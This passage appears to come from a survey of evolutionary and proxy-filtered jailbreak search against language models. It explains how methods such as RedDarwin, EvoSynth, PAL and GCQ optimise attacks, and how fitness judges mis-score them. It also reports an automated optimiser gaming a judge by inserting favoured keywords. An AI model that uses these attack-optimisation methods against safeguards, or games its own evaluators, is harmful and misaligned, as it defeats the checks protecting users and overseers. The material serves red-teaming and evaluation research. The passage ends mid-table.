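Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, applied MAP-Elites to descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each description combines one of six strategies, such as role-play, with one of six text encodings, including plain text. Some descriptions also add a second strategy or a persona. Templates then turn each description into a prompt. The archive has 216 cells because each of the 36 combinations of strategy and encoding is divided into six bands of prompt length.

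Mitra ran the search against four models, with a population of 30 for up to 30 generations. Fitness was 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and 0.8 or more for compliance. The best score was 1.0 on Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training, and 0.8 on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The combinations that worked on GPT-4o-mini differed from those that worked on Gemini, which a single attack success rate would have hidden. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet no strategy scored above 0.4, so the search had no higher-scoring candidates to breed from.

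The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%, and coverage stopped growing at around the twentieth generation. Many of the remaining cells may have been impossible to reach, because every prompt contained the same placeholder request and its length therefore probably depended mostly on the strategy and encoding. The algorithm also puts any candidate into an empty cell, even one that the target refused, so a filled cell may not hold a successful attack. Claude's archive filled up without a single compliant response. Testers who report coverage should therefore also report how many cells hold a prompt that works.

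It is also unclear whether this search needed evolution, since 30 generations of 30 candidates gave it 900 trials, enough to try each of the 36 combinations 25 times. Mitra's judge looked for refusal phrases, and the placeholder named no specific harm, so the results mostly show which framings the models refused rather than which ones produced harmful help.

### Grouping prompts by similarity

An archive protects variety only in the features its designers chose. If two quite different attacks fall in the same cell, the archive keeps only one. Speciation avoids fixed categories by grouping similar prompts into "species" and taking these groups into account when choosing parents. Its results therefore depend on how the software measures similarity.

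In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), Shelar and Desell compared four versions of speciation, which groups similar prompts into species, with a search that didn't use it. They ran each ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. Two versions reached the same median fitness of 0.80 for their 50 best prompts, but their populations were very different. One measured similarity with embeddings, and its 21 species with a best score of at least 0.9 covered 20 topics. The other used a model that estimates whether one text implies another. It put nearly all grouped prompts into one species, and its 70 ungrouped prompts scoring at least 0.9 covered only seven topics, with 34 of them coming from a single starting prompt.

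The second version collapsed because its grouping rule puts A, B and C in one species whenever A resembles B and B resembles C, even if A and C have nothing in common. Variety among the best prompts fell in all five configurations, even with the better grouping.

*Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares speciation with *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor to Rainbow Teaming. RainbowPlus produced prompts that were more spread out by embedding distance, while speciation produced more localized groups of behaviour. Either method could therefore look more varied if a tester reported only one of these measures.

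### Evolving the programs that write prompts

Unlike a prompt, which is fixed once the search has produced it, a program that writes prompts can get a draft from another model, change its approach based on the target's reply, and be reused on a new goal. EvoJail's small encoding programs were a step toward this, and later systems evolve the whole attack procedure.

*Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoSynth, which divides the work of creating attacks among several language-model agents. One proposes an idea for an attack, another writes a program to carry it out, and a third runs the program against the target. If the attack fails, a coordinator decides whether to revise the idea or the code. The code-writing agent receives the target's response and the judge's verdict, and it rewrites the program until it runs and scores above a threshold. EvoSynth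 does not combine programs through crossover, so the process is closer to repeated repair.

With at most 180 target calls per goal, EvoSynth succeeded on an average of 95.9% of goals across seven models, and on 85.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rainbow Teaming, rerun in the same comparison, averaged 35.4% and reached 4% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Chen and colleagues replaced EvoSynth's code-writing agent with a simpler alternative, its average fell to 68.1%, the largest drop from any replacement they tested.

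Chen and colleagues also found that EvoSynth's prompts were more varied than those of X-Teaming, an earlier system of cooperating agents. The median distance between pairs of prompts was about 0.82 for EvoSynth and 0.63 for X-Teaming. They take this as strong evidence that EvoSynth keeps inventing new mechanisms. The inference is weak, because their example program disguises its text differently each time it runs. One program could therefore produce many prompts that look unrelated but exploit the same weakness.

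AgenticRed, by Yuan and colleagues, comes closer to ordinary evolution. Its archive starts with two attack systems designed by people. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes several new systems, and the software tests each on a small set of goals. Only the best one gets a full evaluation and joins the archive. The systems share a memory of failed prompts so they don't try them again. Within six generations, this process found a system that succeeded on 96% of goals against Llama-2-7B. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two starting systems, progress stopped after the second generation.

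Evolving programs instead of prompts didn't prevent collapse. In ten generations of one AgenticRed run, GPT-5 used attack templates ten times and genetic operators ten times. Yuan and colleagues attribute this repetition to GPT-5's training data, which include red-teaming research. In a separate experiment, they changed the fitness score to reward successful prompts for their average distance from the nearest few earlier successes. The successful prompts then kept spreading out over the generations, but the designs of the systems may not have become more varied.

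### RedDarwin

In October 2026, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, took 47 published jailbreak methods as their starting population. They rewrote each as a program with a common interface, which they call a skill. A coding agent then produces new skills with three operators:

- Revision keeps a method's central idea and changes the parts that seem to have caused its failures.
- Combination merges components from two methods into one procedure.
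- Discovery asks for a new method without assigned parents, using the existing skills and past results as background.

The agent runs each candidate, studies its successes and failures, and revises it. RedDarwin then keeps the candidate only if

$$R(\tilde{s}) > R_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{s})$$

where $R$ is the mean ASR, counted by goal, on 50 AdvBench goals and four development models. The reference is the original method for a revision, the parents for a combination, and related skills for a discovery. This rule protects variety in much the same way as an archive does. A revised method has to beat its own original, not the best method in the population, so a weak line of attack can survive and improve.

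To choose parents for combination, RedDarwin looks at how well a skill's offspring have done instead of the skill's own ASR. It represents the value of skill $i$ as a parent by a random draw,

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}\Big(1+\sum_{c\in C_i} R(c),\ \ 1+\sum_{c\in C_i}\big(1-R(c)\big)\Big)$$

where $C_i$ is the set of its tested offspring. A skill with three offspring at 90%, 80% and 70% has the distribution Beta(3.4, 1.6), with a mean of 0.68. A skill with no offspring has a mean of 0.5, but its draws vary more, so it still gets chances to breed. The reason for this design is that a mediocre method may contain a component that works well elsewhere. In the finished population, the components that recurred most often weren't consistently found in the strongest skills.

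Revision improved 44 of the 47 base methods and raised their mean ASR from 18.8% to 47.3%. Combinations beat their stronger parent by 10.7 percentage points on average, and the ten discoveries had a mean ASR of 83.2%. In total, RedDarwin kept 65 of 72 candidates.

These development results probably overstate the gains, because the agent refined each skill on the same goals and models that produced its final score. With 50 goals and four models, the ASRs of two equally good methods can differ by a few points, and repeated revision gives a candidate several chances to score higher. Some of the 44 improvements may be luck, but an average gain of 28.5 points is too large to be explained by luck alone. The selected skills also outperformed the best base methods on new goals and unseen models, although the gains varied widely by model.

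Evaluating an evolved program takes more computation than evaluating a single prompt. Testing 72 candidates once on 50 goals and four models takes 14,400 attack runs, each of which may need several calls to the target, and every round of revision adds more. A proxy model could greatly reduce this computation, but a false rejection would also do more damage, since discarding one program loses every prompt it would have generated.

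## How an attack is scored as a success

An evolutionary search favours whatever its fitness score rewards, including failed attacks that the score wrongly counts as successes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and prompts, to improve attacks on Gemini. Their metric counted a missing response as a success, so early runs sometimes moved towards extremely long prompts that crashed the servers and scored well without jailbreaking the model. The researchers reduced the problem by counting a missing response as a failure.

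Such an error spreads through the population as the algorithm breeds new prompts from the wrongly scored ones. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation can amplify a judge's bias towards false successes, and recommends a judge that scores empty responses and gibberish as harmless.

### Refusal phrases

Testers mostly use four kinds of score: the absence of refusal phrases, the probability of a fixed opening, a language model's grade, and a human label. The library model from the earlier example shows how the first two go wrong. Suppose someone asks when the Elm Street branch opens on Saturday, and only a response that gives the time should count as a success. The list of refusal phrases includes "I'm sorry", and the fixed opening is "Sure, the branch opens".

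| Response | Score by refusal phrases | Score by fixed opening | Gives the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry for the delay. It opens at nine." | Failure | Failure | Yes |
| "Sure, the branch opens when it suits most visitors." | Success | Success | No |
| "Saturday: 9 to 5." | Success | Failure | Yes |
| "That's a question for the librarian." | Success | Failure | No |

Each score applies to only one response. Refusal matching remains popular because it is free and always scores the same response the same way. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies it to about 215,000 responses. A response counts as a success if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases, and isn't an error or a block from the provider.

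This rule misses harmful responses that come with an apology, and it counts evasive, irrelevant or useless responses as successes. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a model asked for instructions for an explosive device sometimes gave a food recipe and called the ingredients bomb ingredients. Sun and Karafili's search stops at the first response that isn't a refusal, so an evasive reply can also end the search for a goal before any prompt has worked.

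### A fixed opening

For a request $q$, an added suffix $x$ and a compliant opening $y$, the second score is

$$f(x) = \log p_\theta(y \mid q, x)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the opening. PAL, the 2024 proxy-guided attack, uses a score of this kind, which can rank even prompts that the model refuses.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured PAL's success on 50 harmful goals in two ways. They counted the goals for which the target repeated the chosen opening word for word, and those for which it gave a response that was clearly harmful and could help an attacker. Two of the researchers labelled each response for the second count and settled disagreements by discussion. Both columns give the ASR by goal, for the version of PAL that also trains the proxy on the target's responses:

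| Target | Repeated the opening | Harmful by human label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 18% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 12% | 74% |

Only 6 of the 37 successful attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 produced the string that the search was optimising for. Some of the other responses had "here's" instead of "here is", and some began directly with the content. The choice of measure also reversed the order of the models. Llama 2 looked the easiest to attack when success was judged by string matching, but it was the hardest according to human labels. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal among attacks, where changing the evaluation procedure moved one family from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

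PAL also saves queries with a shortcut that makes its score harsher. If one candidate's response matches more of the opening than the rest, all other candidates receive the worst possible score, regardless of what else their responses contain. A response like "Saturday: 9 to 5" would lose to a partial match with no useful content. The search still worked, presumably because a prompt that makes one compliant opening likely tends to make others likely too.

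The opposite error is to count a response as a success because it opens by agreeing to the request, even if it never fulfils it. According to *ECHO* (2026), earlier studies found that prompts which do well on this score often produce incomplete or unfaithful content. ECHO's own search instead uses the harmfulness of the whole response, so it depends on how well a judge can recognise harm.

### A language model's grade

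A language model can grade the content of a response instead of its first words. StrongREJECT, a widely used scheme, scores refusals as zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared StrongREJECT with five other judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES, which splits the harmful request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each, performed best on both sets. On the first set, it agreed with 92.3% of the human labels and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes.

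The second set was harder because it contained no refusals. Humans had labelled 73 of its 330 responses as successes. The JailbreakBench judge matched the human labels on 85.5% of responses, but its precision, the share of passed responses that humans also counted as successes, was only 64.7%. These figures imply that it passed 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Most of these mistakes cancel out in the ASR, which would be 26% instead of 22%, but a search that chose its parents from those 85 responses would take more than a third of them from failures.

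Other judges err mainly by missing successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 labelled responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful ones, with a precision of 84%. Three general models with a short grading prompt found between 6% and 65%. When a refusal sentence was added before harmful text that these three had correctly flagged, they reversed 39% to 88% of their verdicts. The three were small models with an untuned prompt, so a stronger judge should do better. Still, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that a combination of three automated evaluators missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that humans had identified, and 33% of those in biology, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. An evolutionary search that misses a successful prompt can also lose the prompts that would have descended from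 it.

Many judges also give different verdicts when run again on the same response. If each of 20 borderline responses has a 30% chance of passing, at least one is almost certain to pass. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes running the judge several times and requiring every verdict to agree. With three runs, the chance of passing falls to 2.7% for each response and 42% for at least one of the 20. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't filter out responses that the judge wrongly passes every time.

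### Human labels

Researchers usually check the other scores against human labels, but those labels depend on the labellers' instructions. Sitawarin and colleagues required a response to actually help an attacker. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, instead labelled whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it wouldn't run. An evolutionary search that selected prompts using such labels could fill its population with prompts that produce useless answers.

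People also make some of the same mistakes as automated judges. In Gao's study, two annotators disagreed on 5 of 80 responses, all of which turned out to be harmful. In two cases, the refusal sentence at the start of the response had misled one annotator.

Time is the main obstacle to using human labels as fitness scores. At one minute per response, one person would need 240 hours to label the 14,400 attack runs in one round of RedDarwin. Testers therefore have people check a judge's scores on a sample and let the judge score the rest.

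### Where to set the threshold

If a judge grades on a scale, the tester has to choose the lowest grade that counts as a success. In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) evolved templates that compress a conversation of several turns into one prompt. They had GPT-4.1 grade the responses from 0 to 1, and they raised the success threshold from 0.25 in preliminary runs to 0.70 to avoid early saturation. When nearly every candidate passes, a pass-or-fail score can't separate the better ones from the rest.

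With the higher threshold of 0.70, the search ran for five generations and produced two new templates. This run also targeted GPT-4.1, and 103 of its 230 attempts (44.8%) succeeded. The higher threshold kept the search going, but there is little sign that it led to better attacks. The success rate was about 50% in the first generation and about 38% in the fifth. The two new templates succeeded on 47.5% and 37.5% of attempts, and the three original ones on 52%, 52% and 34%. With only 40 or 50 attempts per template, these differences could be due to chance.

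Kim and colleagues then tried all five templates on five models, with 100 prompts for each combination. Success averaged 64.8% on Qwen3-235B, 64.4% on GPT-4.1 and 47.0% on Claude 4 Sonnet. None of the 500 attempts on either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, meaning that no response reached the 0.70 threshold. The success rate would be zero whether every response scored 0 or many scored 0.65, but scores of 0.65 would be much more useful for guiding a search. A tester can keep that information by using raw scores to choose which attacks to breed and applying the threshold only when reporting results.

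Longer responses also tended to get higher raw grades, with a correlation of 0.34 on GPT-4.1. Some of this is probably legitimate, since refusals are short and deserve low grades. But if the judge also gives higher grades for length itself, the search can raise fitness by evolving prompts that make the target write more.

### Why a judge can pass its check and still mislead a search

Yuan and colleagues checked AgenticRed's judge on 200 randomly chosen pairs of goals and responses. Five annotators labelled each pair, and the majority vote decided the correct label. The annotators confirmed 138 of the 151 responses that the judge had scored as successes, for a precision of 0.91. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real successes found, was 0.92. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attacks were good jailbreaks and did not merely exploit the judge.

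The check supports that conclusion for results like those in the sample, where the annotators counted 148 of 200 responses as successes. Precision would be much lower at a stage of the search when few candidates work. The judge passed 93% of real successes in the sample and a quarter of failures. At the same rates, if 50 of 1,000 candidates worked, it would pass about 47 real successes and 238 failures, for a precision of about 16%. The true figure would probably be higher, because many early failures are plain refusals that a judge easily rejects. But selection removes those refusals and leaves the failures that the judge is most likely to mistake for successes.

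Picking the highest scores also picks out errors, even if the errors average zero. Let a candidate's score be $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the judge's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected error at a given score is

$$E[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If these are equal, half of any high score is error. The best of 1,000 candidates would then score about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the average, of which 2.3 would be error. A random sample would show an average error of zero and a respectable correlation of 0.71 between score and quality.

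*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents rather than jailbreaking, describes a judge that favoured certain keywords. An automated optimiser found this pattern and rewrote the prompt so that every answer included those keywords. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the small set used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

For jailbreaks, Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels on responses to five attacks against four open models. On a balanced selection of these responses, four established judges did little better than chance on average. The researchers had labelled only responses that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already passed. This makes the test harder than Mu's or Gao's, but also more relevant to evolutionary search, where the surviving attacks have already scored well with a judge.

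Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks were optimised further. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied ASR by the judge's precision. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some goals the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several responses that the judge passes for each goal, instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 40% chance of being a real success, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five is. The gain is smaller if the five come from sibling prompts that share the same flaw.

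Testers can also keep one judge out of the search. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which evolves attackers and defenders together, uses the HarmBench classifier during training and a different judge, WildGuard, for the final evaluation. A human check can focus on doubtful cases. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), an annotator labelled 250 responses, including extra ones that scored just above or below the success threshold. The annotator agreed with the judge on 80%, and adjusting for the disagreements didn't change the main ordering of the experimental conditions. Attacks that survive an evolutionary search need a separate check of this kind.

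### Rewrites that make the request harmless

A judge can assess a response correctly and still record a false success if mutation has changed what the prompt asks for. Suppose the library model refuses to reveal what a named reader has borrowed. A mutation changes the question to "What might someone who likes gardening borrow?", and the model answers fully. A judge that receives only the new question and the answer can reasonably call the answer complete, although the model has revealed nothing private. Mutation can easily drift this way, because making a request harmless is a simple way to stop a model from refusing it.

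The basic safeguard is to judge the response against the original request, as Kim and colleagues do. *Peer Pressure* also checks the rewritten prompt. An attacker gets no credit if its prompt leaves the original topic or if the target's response is harmless.

Kramár and colleagues use a stricter definition in their study of monitors that flag harmful prompts to Gemini. An attack succeeds only if it meets two conditions. The monitor must not flag the prompt, and an automated rater must find the response at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. A rewrite that softens the request therefore fails, even if Gemini answers it in full. By this definition, AlphaEvolve raised the success rate of single-turn attacks from 20% to 26%.

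The comparison still depends on an automated rater, and its strictness varies with the baseline answer. A weak response can count as a success if the untrained version answered poorly, while a response that gives some harmful help can count as a failure if the untrained version's answer was very detailed. Google hasn't released that version of Gemini, so outside testers would need another source of baseline answers.

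## How a proxy-model filter works

A refusal check, a fixed opening and a judge's grade all require either a response from the target or some of its probabilities. The jailbreak taxonomy *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes genetic attacks as normally taking their fitness from the target's responses, so a tester has to add a proxy-model filter to the loop as an extra step.

The idea is older than language models. *A new Taxonomy of Global Optimization Algorithms* (Stork, Eiben and Bartz-Beielstein, 2018) describes it for engineering problems in which a single simulation can take weeks. The search runs on a faster approximation, and only promising solutions are checked with the full simulation. These approximations are mostly statistical models fitted to earlier results from the full simulation. A proxy language model, however, has usually been trained by someone else for other purposes,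 so a tester can't assume that it resembles the target.

### Four uses of a proxy

Testers use proxies in four ways, which differ mainly in how much the search learns from the target.

| Use | What happens on the proxy | What the search learns from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail gate | Each candidate runs on the proxy, and only those that succeed there go to the target | Results for the candidates that passed, if the tester breeds from them |
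| Ranking | Every candidate gets a proxy score, and the best *K* go to the target | *K* results per round, which can determine the next parents |
| Proxy-only search | The whole search runs on the proxy, and the finished prompts go to the target once | Nothing |
| Refitted proxy | The tester trains the proxy on the target's responses | The responses themselves, which change the proxy's later scores for all candidates |

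A tester can combine refitting with any of the other three.

A gate and a ranking behave differently when the number of target calls is fixed. Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidates and can make only 50 calls to the target. If the proxy is easy to jailbreak, 700 candidates might pass the gate, and the tester still has to choose among them. If it is hard to jailbreak, perhaps none pass, and the search gets no feedback from the target. A ranking always produces 50 candidates, even if all 1,000 failed on the proxy, but it needs a score that distinguishes between failures.

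### PAL's ranking filter

PAL, the 2024 attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, is the clearest early ranking filter. In each round it cuts 128 variants of one suffix to 32. Let $C_t$ be the 128 candidates in round $t$, and let $L_P$ and $L_T$ be the losses on the proxy and the target, which are low when a compliant opening is probable. The filter and the choice of the next parent are then

$$S_t = \text{the 32 candidates in } C_t \text{ with the lowest } L_P, \qquad x_{t+1} = \arg\min_{x \in S_t} L_T(x)$$

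A proxy error can keep the best candidate out of the 32, but it can't make a worse candidate beat a better one within the 32.

PAL is a gradient-guided search with a single parent and no crossover, but the same filter would fit into an evolutionary loop between breeding and scoring:

```
breed N children by crossover and mutation
score all N on the proxy
send the best K to the target
score the K responses
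population = elites + the K children
```

This loop has to breed more children than the population can hold. If a search with a population of ten bred ten children and kept three, it would quickly lose variety. Children that never reach the target have no target score. Using their proxy scores instead would be a mistake, because the same loss can mean compliance on one model and refusal on another.

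Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL on 50 harmful goals from AdvBench, with at most 25,000 target queries per goal and Vicuna-7B as the proxy. Human labelers judged that it succeeded on 48% of goals against Llama-2-7B. A version without the proxy, which sampled its candidates at random, succeeded on 26%.

That is a gap of 11 goals out of 50, but it can't be attributed to the filter alone, because removing the proxy also removed PAL's source of gradients and its starting suffix, which it finds by attacking the proxy before it sends anything to the target. Another experiment in the paper suggests that gradients matter somewhat. With full access to Llama 2, the paper's improved version of GCG made the model repeat the chosen opening within 1,000 steps for 94% of goals with gradients and 78% without. Those gradients came from the target itself, and a proxy's are presumably less useful. A tester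 could isolate the filter's effect by keeping the gradients and the starting suffix but choosing at random which 32 of the 128 candidates to send to the target.

The filter saved queries by passing on only 32 of the 128 candidates in each round. Scoring one candidate in full could take about 36 queries, because the interface returned only a few probabilities at a time. At that rate, 32 candidates use 1,152 queries per round, and a budget of 25,000 lasts 21 rounds. Scoring all 128 would use up the budget after five. PAL also stopped scoring poor candidates early, so it completed more rounds than this, but the filter still allowed a longer search.

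### Refitting the proxy

PAL can also train the proxy on the target's responses after each round, to make the two models more alike in the region that the search is exploring. The results were mixed. Both measures below give the ASR by goal:

| Target | Harmful by human label, without → with refitting | Repeated the opening, without → with refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48% → 42% | 38% → 36% |
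| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 78% → 84% | 28% → 18% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 70% → 74% | 16% → 12% |

Judged by human labels, refitting appears to have hurt on one target and helped on two, but each change amounts to only two or three goals out of 50. Refitting did worse on all three targets on the measure the search was optimising. It also raised the average effort needed for a first success by between a quarter and two thirds. These results give little reason to use refitting, at least in this form. Each round supplies only 32 responses to very similar prompts, which may be too narrow a sample to learn from.

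*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports better results from broader training, in which proxies were trained on a target's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks found on these proxies succeeded on the target more often than those found on the original proxies, at every attack strength compared. The experiment measured transfer from a proxy to a target, so it doesn't show whether the same training would improve a ranking filter.

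### Why a model that never refuses can still rank candidates

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic et al., 2024) tested proxies on a harder task than jailbreaking. Its attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), succeeds only if the target produces a specific harmful string word for word. AutoDAN, an early evolutionary attack, did this for only 1 of 574 strings on Vicuna 7B.

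With the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna as the proxy and the 7-billion-parameter version as the target, a search that used only the proxy had a success rate of 0.000. The rate was 0.388 when the proxy's gradients ranked the possible edits and the target scored the resulting candidates, and 0.791 when the target served as its own proxy. The increase from zero to 0.388 shows how much feedback from the target can matter, but the search could score up to 256,000 candidates on the target for each string, with 512 candidates per step and up to 500 steps.

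Their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more frugal. It kept the 128 best prompts so far, much like a population that reproduces by mutation alone. In each round it took the best prompt, made 8,192 variants with one token changed, ranked them by loss on a local proxy, and sent the top 32 to the target. It succeeded on 86% of strings, at up to 20 cents per string. Much of this success came from the starting prompts, which produced 28% of the strings before the search began. With random starting prompts, the attack succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings.

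The proxy was Mistral 7B, a base model, which means that its developers had trained it to continue text but not to refuse requests. Hayase and colleagues note that this makes it unsuitable for a proxy-only attack. It could still be useful for ranking, as a harmless example shows. Suppose a library model refuses any request without the word "please", and a base model with no such rule is the proxy. The losses below are invented and measure how improbable each model finds a helpful opening:

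| Request | Proxy loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: "When does the Elm Street branch open?" | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| B: "When does Elm Street open?" | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| C: "Elm Street, when?" | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| D: "Elm Street, when, please?" | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The base model would answer all four requests. A gate would therefore pass everything and save nothing, and a proxy-only search would stop at A, which the target refuses. But the proxy puts A, B and C in the right order, because the target's rule adds about 8 to the loss of each. In general,

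$$L_T(x) = L_P(x) + r(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the difference between the two models on prompt $x$. Ranking by $L_P$ works if $r$ is nearly the same for all the candidates, however large it is. A gate depends on the size of $r$ as well.

Request D shows the limit of this argument. It is the only request the target would answer, but the proxy ranks it last because "please" makes no difference to the base model. A base model can identify a better-worded prompt, but it cannot identify one that works by weakening a refusal, because it was never trained to refuse.

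GCQ avoided much of this problem. Its candidates in each round differed from their parent by one token, so $r$ probably varied little. Getting a model to reproduce a string also depends less on refusal than jailbreaking it does. Crossover produces children that differ much more from one another, so a proxy that ranks small edits well may rank them less accurately.

Hayase and colleagues also tried their attack without a proxy. On Vicuna 7B, a version that chose tokens at random outperformed the original GCG by about 30%, partly because it focused its trials on the most promising position in the suffix. A better search can therefore replace some of what a proxy provides.

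### How much a filter saves

If one trial costs $c_P$ on the proxy and $c_T$ on the target, a round with $N$ candidates costs $Nc_T$ without a filter and $Nc_P + Kc_T$ with one. The filter saves money when

$$\frac{c_P}{c_T} < 1 - \frac{K}{N}$$

PAL's filter avoids 75% of target trials, so it saves resources overall if a proxy trial uses less than three quarters of the resources of a target trial. GCQ's filter avoids 99.6% of target trials but needs 256 proxy trials for each one it runs.

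A proxy's ranking is useful only if it beats a random choice of the same size. Using fewer target calls doesn't show that the proxy predicts anything, because sending 32 random candidates uses the same number of calls as sending the 32 that the proxy ranks highest.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, adjust *K* according to how well the two models agree. They first applied the method to GCG:

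1. The proxy scores all 512 candidates in a round.
2. The target scores a random 32 of them, the probe set.
3. The software compares the two models' rankings of those 32 and computes an agreement score, $\alpha$.
4. The target scores the proxy's top $(1-\alpha) \times 512/8$ candidates, and the best candidate from either set goes forward.

With GPT-2 as the proxy and Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, $\alpha$ averaged 0.45. At that value, about 35 candidates pass the filter, so the target scores roughly 67 candidates instead of 512. Time per round fell from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. ASR by goal, judged by checking for refusal phrases, rose from 69% to 81%.

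It isn't clear that GPT-2's ranking deserves the credit. Zhao and colleagues define agreement as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{3\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

where $k$ is the size of the probe set and $d_i$ is the difference between a candidate's ranks on the two models. The usual rank correlation, Spearman's, has a 6 in place of the 3. With a 3, unrelated rankings score about 0.5, and an average of 0.45 would mean that GPT-2 did no better than chance. If their software used the usual formula, as their pseudocode suggests, 0.45 is moderate agreement.

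Their other experiments suggest that random sampling plays a large role. On a separate set of goals, plain GCG succeeded on 66%. A version with a much stricter filter, in which the target scored the 32 random candidates and only about four of the proxy's choices, succeeded on 60% in less than a quarter of the time. In another version, the probe set contained as many candidates as the whole batch. If it included each candidate once, the target scored all of them, and the search should have performed the same as plain GCG. It succeeded on 87% of goals, so the rise in ASR must come at least partly from chance or some other difference between the programs, though this doesn't affect the time saved.

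Zhao and colleagues also added their filter to AutoDAN, which directly tests proxy ranking in an evolutionary search. They tested both versions of AutoDAN on Llama 2, with GPT-2 as the proxy. The plain genetic version ran 2.3 times faster with the filter, and its ASR barely changed, from 56.2% to 55.9%. The version that also varies sentences and words ran 2.5 times faster, and its ASR rose from 60.8% to 62.1%. The method needs the target's probabilities for every candidate it scores, and Zhao and colleagues restrict it to open models. It saves computing time for testers who already have the target on their own machines.

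### Recent evolutionary pipelines

Some recent evolutionary systems filter candidates in a similar way but without a proxy. *FlashRT* (2026), which adapts AutoDAN to prompt injection, ranks each generation's candidates by how probable they make the desired answer and generates full responses only for the top *K*. Both steps run on the target, so differences between a proxy and the target can't distort the ranking, but scoring each candidate still requires access to the target.

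*REPRO* runs a compressed local model that fits on a single consumer graphics card, but uses it to analyse failures rather than to stand in for the target. The system sorts the target's refusals by type of defence, looks up strategies for countering each type, and records which ones it has already tried. REPRO reached an ASR of 100% on three benchmarks across 36 target models, with substantially fewer target queries per goal than earlier attacks that rely on output scores, which suggests that learning more from each refusal is another way to reduce target queries.

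Kim and colleagues evolved attack templates on GPT-4.1 and then tried them on other models. This is a proxy-only search in form, although GPT-4.1 is not a cheap proxy. The search could not adapt to GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the templates never succeeded on either model. AgenticRed's tests on commercial models also came after a proxy-only search.

*Claudini* (2026) searches for attack algorithms instead of individual prompts, using only proxy models. A coding agent wrote and revised the algorithms over 100 experiments on three small open models. The best one then succeeded on all 50 test cases of a prompt-injection task against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. However, only the algorithm transferred. It used Meta-SecAlign's own gradients to build each attack, so the final prompts were built with all the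 feedback that PAL's proxy was meant to replace.

In a side experiment, the researchers started the agent with only GCG. The agent found Zhao and colleagues' filter online and downloaded a small Qwen model to use as the proxy, but it still did much worse than an agent that started with the full library of earlier attacks.

### Sending one prompt or all of them

Proxy-only searches are also common outside evolutionary work. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) builds its prompts on a surrogate without information from the target. The transfer tests in *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) use a gradient-guided search on one fixed model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then run the finished attacks on the other models in a set of 46.

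At the end of such a search, the tester must decide how many prompts to send. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared sending the target only the best prompt for each goal with sending every prompt the search had produced. In its method, one language model writes prompts, a second turns a ranking of their losses into written advice, and a third uses the advice to revise the instructions for the next batch. For this comparison, the losses came from a proxy, Llama-2-7B. At the standard settings of 16 prompts in each of 15 rounds, the first option takes one call to the target per goal and the second takes up to 240. The table gives the ASR by goal on 50 HarmBench goals for targets that all date from 2024.

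| Target | Best prompt only | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
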